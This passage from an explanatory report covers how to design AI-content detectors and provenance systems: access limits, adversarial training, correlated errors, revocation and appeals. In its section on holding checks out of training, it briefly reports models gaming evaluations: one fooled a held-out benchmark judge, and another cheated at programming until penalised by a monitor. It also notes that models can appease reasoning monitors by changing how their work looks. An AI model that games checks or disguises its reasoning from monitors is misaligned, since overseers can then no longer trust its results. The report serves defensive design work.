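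How much access people should have to a verifier depends on whether it relies on a secret. Checking a digital signature reveals nothing that helps a forger, so that check can be open to everybody. Each answer from a content detector or watermark detector gives a forger useful information, so a reasonable compromise is to give the public a limited number of plain verdicts and let vetted researchers see scores and run large tests.

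The original California act required each company's detection tool to be free, public and usable by other software. It allowed "reasonable limitations" on access to deal with demonstrable security risks, but barred companies from collecting users' personal information, apart from contact details volunteered with feedback. This protects privacy but makes it hard to notice when one person is behind 200 accounts.

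Bontcheva and colleagues also require a free tool, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content. They encourage limits on queries, and let companies reserve unreliable text-watermark detectors for verified experts. These provisions fit the advice from Microsoft. Two others could help forgers:

- Regulators, news organizations, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must have free access with no limit on the number of queries. That makes a stolen newsroom account valuable.
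- A company may meet its duty by publishing a specification from which anyone can build a detector. With a green-list text watermark, the same specification would show forgers how to write marked text.

### Train and test against attackers who adapt

Adversarial training means training a detector on examples made to fool it. It cut the success rate of black-box attacks on Microsoft's image detector from 41% to 2%, but that figure may not apply to new attacks, because the detector learns to recognize the kinds of changes in its training images and an attacker can switch to another kind. A fair test has to let the attacker study the improved detector and design a new attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 published defenses for image classifiers and similar systems this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They defeated all 13, even though the developers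 had tried to test their defenses against attackers who adapt.

A low success rate also offers less protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance, 50 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Before the extra training, two attempts at 41% would have given about the same chance. An attacker now needs about 25 times as many attempts, which is a real improvement, particularly if the detector also limits queries. Repeated attempts on one picture probably aren't independent, so some pictures may never get through and others may get through quickly.

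Adversarial training often makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Developers should report the false positive rate before and after this training, because a detector could resist attacks by flagging more inputs of every kind. They also have to repeat the training as new generators and attacks appear.

The EU code requires companies to assess how well their marks withstand ordinary changes (such as cropping, screenshots and paraphrasing) and deliberate attacks (including copying a mark onto other content), but it sets no maximum error rate. Companies decide which attacks are plausible and use their own tests until recognized benchmarks exist. Hiring outside experts to attack the system is optional. A company could therefore comply while testing only the attacks it already knows how to stop.

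The code also asks that a text watermark survive paraphrasing and word changes, and that the system reveal when someone has altered marked content to misrepresent its origin. The forgery experiments showed that a single mark can't do both, so companies would probably need something like the two-mark designs.

### Combine checks that fail in different ways

Two verifiers that each miss 10% of fakes will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and they still miss 10%. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

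m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The next table uses m = 10% and also assumes that each verifier wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, with the same correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Fakes that both miss | Genuine items that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

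A modest correlation of 0.25 between the verifiers' errors more than triples the share of fakes that get through. However, independent errors produce more false flags if one flag is enough to reject an item. Requiring both verifiers to flag an item before rejecting it reduces false accusations. With independent errors, this rule would reject only one genuine item in 10,000, but it would let 19% of fakes through.

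Real detectors share some of their errors but not all. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors, for example, together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Fully independent errors would have produced about 21%, and identical errors 1%. Two verifiers' separate error rates don't show how much their mistakes overlap, so the only way to find out is to run both on the same items and count the mistakes they share.

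An attacker can also deliberately defeat the independence of two detectors. If a forger tests each fake on two public detectors and posts only those that pass both, every posted fake will pass both, even if the two detectors rarely miss the same ordinary fake.

Combining different kinds of evidence is better than adding a second detector of the same kind. Someone who fools an image detector still has to explain why a second photographer recorded a different scene, or why the building in the picture doesn't appear on satellite images. AI judges need variety too, since the reasoning judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues shared the gold-standard judge's blind spots. Checks of different kinds usually take longer and often need a person, so they make most sense for disputed or important items.

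The EU code lets companies rely on shared marks and detectors, and by February 2, 2027 signatories must make their watermark detection work together in some way. This is useful because a person with a suspicious picture shouldn't have to try 20 companies' tools. But if many companies use the same watermark, a forger who learns to copy it could implicate all of them. SynthID already marks several companies' pictures. Giving each company its own key should limit the damage.

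### Keep some checks out of training

Training against a check weakens it as evidence, so developers should keep some other checks out of training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three outside judges. But a check can lose value even if it never provides a training signal. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model and measures each with a held-out test whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest version. If the developer then adjusts the training, reruns the test and keeps whatever scores best, the test gradually becomes part of the training process.

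One remedy is to keep two held-out checks, using the first to compare versions and saving the second for the final decision. The second check should also be of a different kind, because Liu and colleagues' model fooled a benchmark judge that was not used in its training. Fresh ratings from people are a good candidate, though they are expensive and people have blind spots too.

A model can't learn from a check that is held back from training, and that loss can be large. In the programming experiment with penalties, using an accurate monitor to penalize cheating made the model more honest and better at programming. The case for holding a check back is strongest when a model can satisfy it by changing how its work looks, as with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

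Operators of public detectors have less control because other people can train models against their tools. For example, a humanizer company could reward its model whenever a detector accepts the rewritten text as human. Query limits make this slower and more expensive. The operator could also keep a second detector private and compare its verdicts with the public one's. If the two begin to disagree more often, someone may have learned to beat the public version.

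The EU code applies this principle to testing. Companies must, as far as possible, measure the reliability of their marks on data they didn't use to train or develop the system.

### Plan for stolen keys and broken marks

A verifier that many people trust will probably fail at some point, so its designers should decide in advance how to revoke a bad key or mark. Validators should also check for revocation every time. When Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates, validators didn't check by default.

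Designers have to decide what a validator does when it can't reach the revocation service. If it accepts the file anyway, a forger who blocks the connection can use a stolen key. If it rejects the file, an attacker who shuts down the service makes every genuine photograph fail. Young and colleagues list this kind of shutdown as a threat and note that someone could time it to support a disinformation campaign. A sensible compromise is to display "signature valid, revocation not checked" and keep a recent copy of the revocation list on the device.

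A company can revoke only the certificates it knows about. DigiNotar missed the false certificate for Google because it had no complete record of what the intruders had issued. Google engineers designed a system called Certificate Transparency in response to this kind of failure. It has three main parts:

1. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts.
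2. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with such receipts. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
3. Website owners, or services that work for them, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

Each log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash represents the whole log. Nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed, because that would change the final hash. The structure also makes checking fast. Proving that one certificate is among a billion takes only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

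Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs, makes false certificates hard to hide, though it doesn't prevent them. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. But the logs help only if somebody reads them. In 2025, Cloudflare learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued a dozen unauthorized certificates for one of its services, some of them more than a year earlier. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

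A similar log for cameras could reveal a certificate that someone had obtained in a manufacturer's name. It wouldn't have exposed the Nikon flaw, because those certificates were genuine. Logging the signed records would reveal more. Young and colleagues propose studying shared databases in which photographers could store their records. If someone later signed a copy of a real photograph as AI-made, the earlier entry would be evidence against the claim. But even an entry containing only a hash and a time could help a government work out when and where a protester took a picture, so a public log would need strict limits on what it reveals.

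Watermarks also need a replacement plan, and Young and colleagues recommend being ready to switch to a new one. The EU code requires any replacement detector to recognize content with the old mark. This is useful if the company only wants a better watermark, but if forgers have learned to copy the old one, the new detector will keep accepting their work. The company could comply and still limit the harm by reporting old marks separately, with a warning that others can now copy them.

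### Let the accused answer

In the essay example, 95 of the 545 flagged students were innocent. Suppose the university investigates each case before imposing a penalty, and the investigation clears 80% of the innocent students and 10% of the guilty ones. It then punishes 19 innocent students and 405 guilty ones, so the innocent share of those punished falls from 17% to 4.5%. But the university has to conduct 545 investigations and lets 45 more guilty students go.

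The benefit depends on whether investigators look for other evidence. If they mostly confirm the detector's report, clearing only 10% of the innocent students and none of the guilty, about 16% of those punished are still innocent. An investigator could ask the student to explain the essay's argument or write about the subject in person. Running the essay through a similar detector would add little, because it might make the same mistake. Drafts and revision histories can help, but some students fake them and others don't keep them.

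Appeals also help the people who run a verifier find its mistakes. They should record which flags people overturn, but verify those results before training on them, because attackers could poison the data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a university that almost always follows a detector's result when judging essays might not escape the rule by having a person sign the decision, although the case concerned only credit.

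In 2026, California's legislature passed a narrower rule for employers, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947), which was awaiting the governor's signature or veto in mid-September. It would stop employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the basis of an automated system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate its output, and the worker would receive a notice and could ask what data it had used. The word "corroborate" is important because a manager who only reads the score and agrees with it has not corroborated it.

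The EU code does less for people who are wrongly accused because of a verifier's error. Organizations that label AI content should let people report errors and should correct them quickly, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary of the code. That covers a mistaken label on a website, but not a stranger who posts a detector's result for someone else's photograph.

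The code requires that anyone who checks a file be able to download a digitally signed result that includes the time, the tool's name or address and a hash of the file. This could help in that situation if signed results became common. A journalist could ask an accuser for one instead of accepting a chatbot screenshot or a heatmap, then check that it came from a real detector and that the accuser had submitted the original photograph, not a screenshot.
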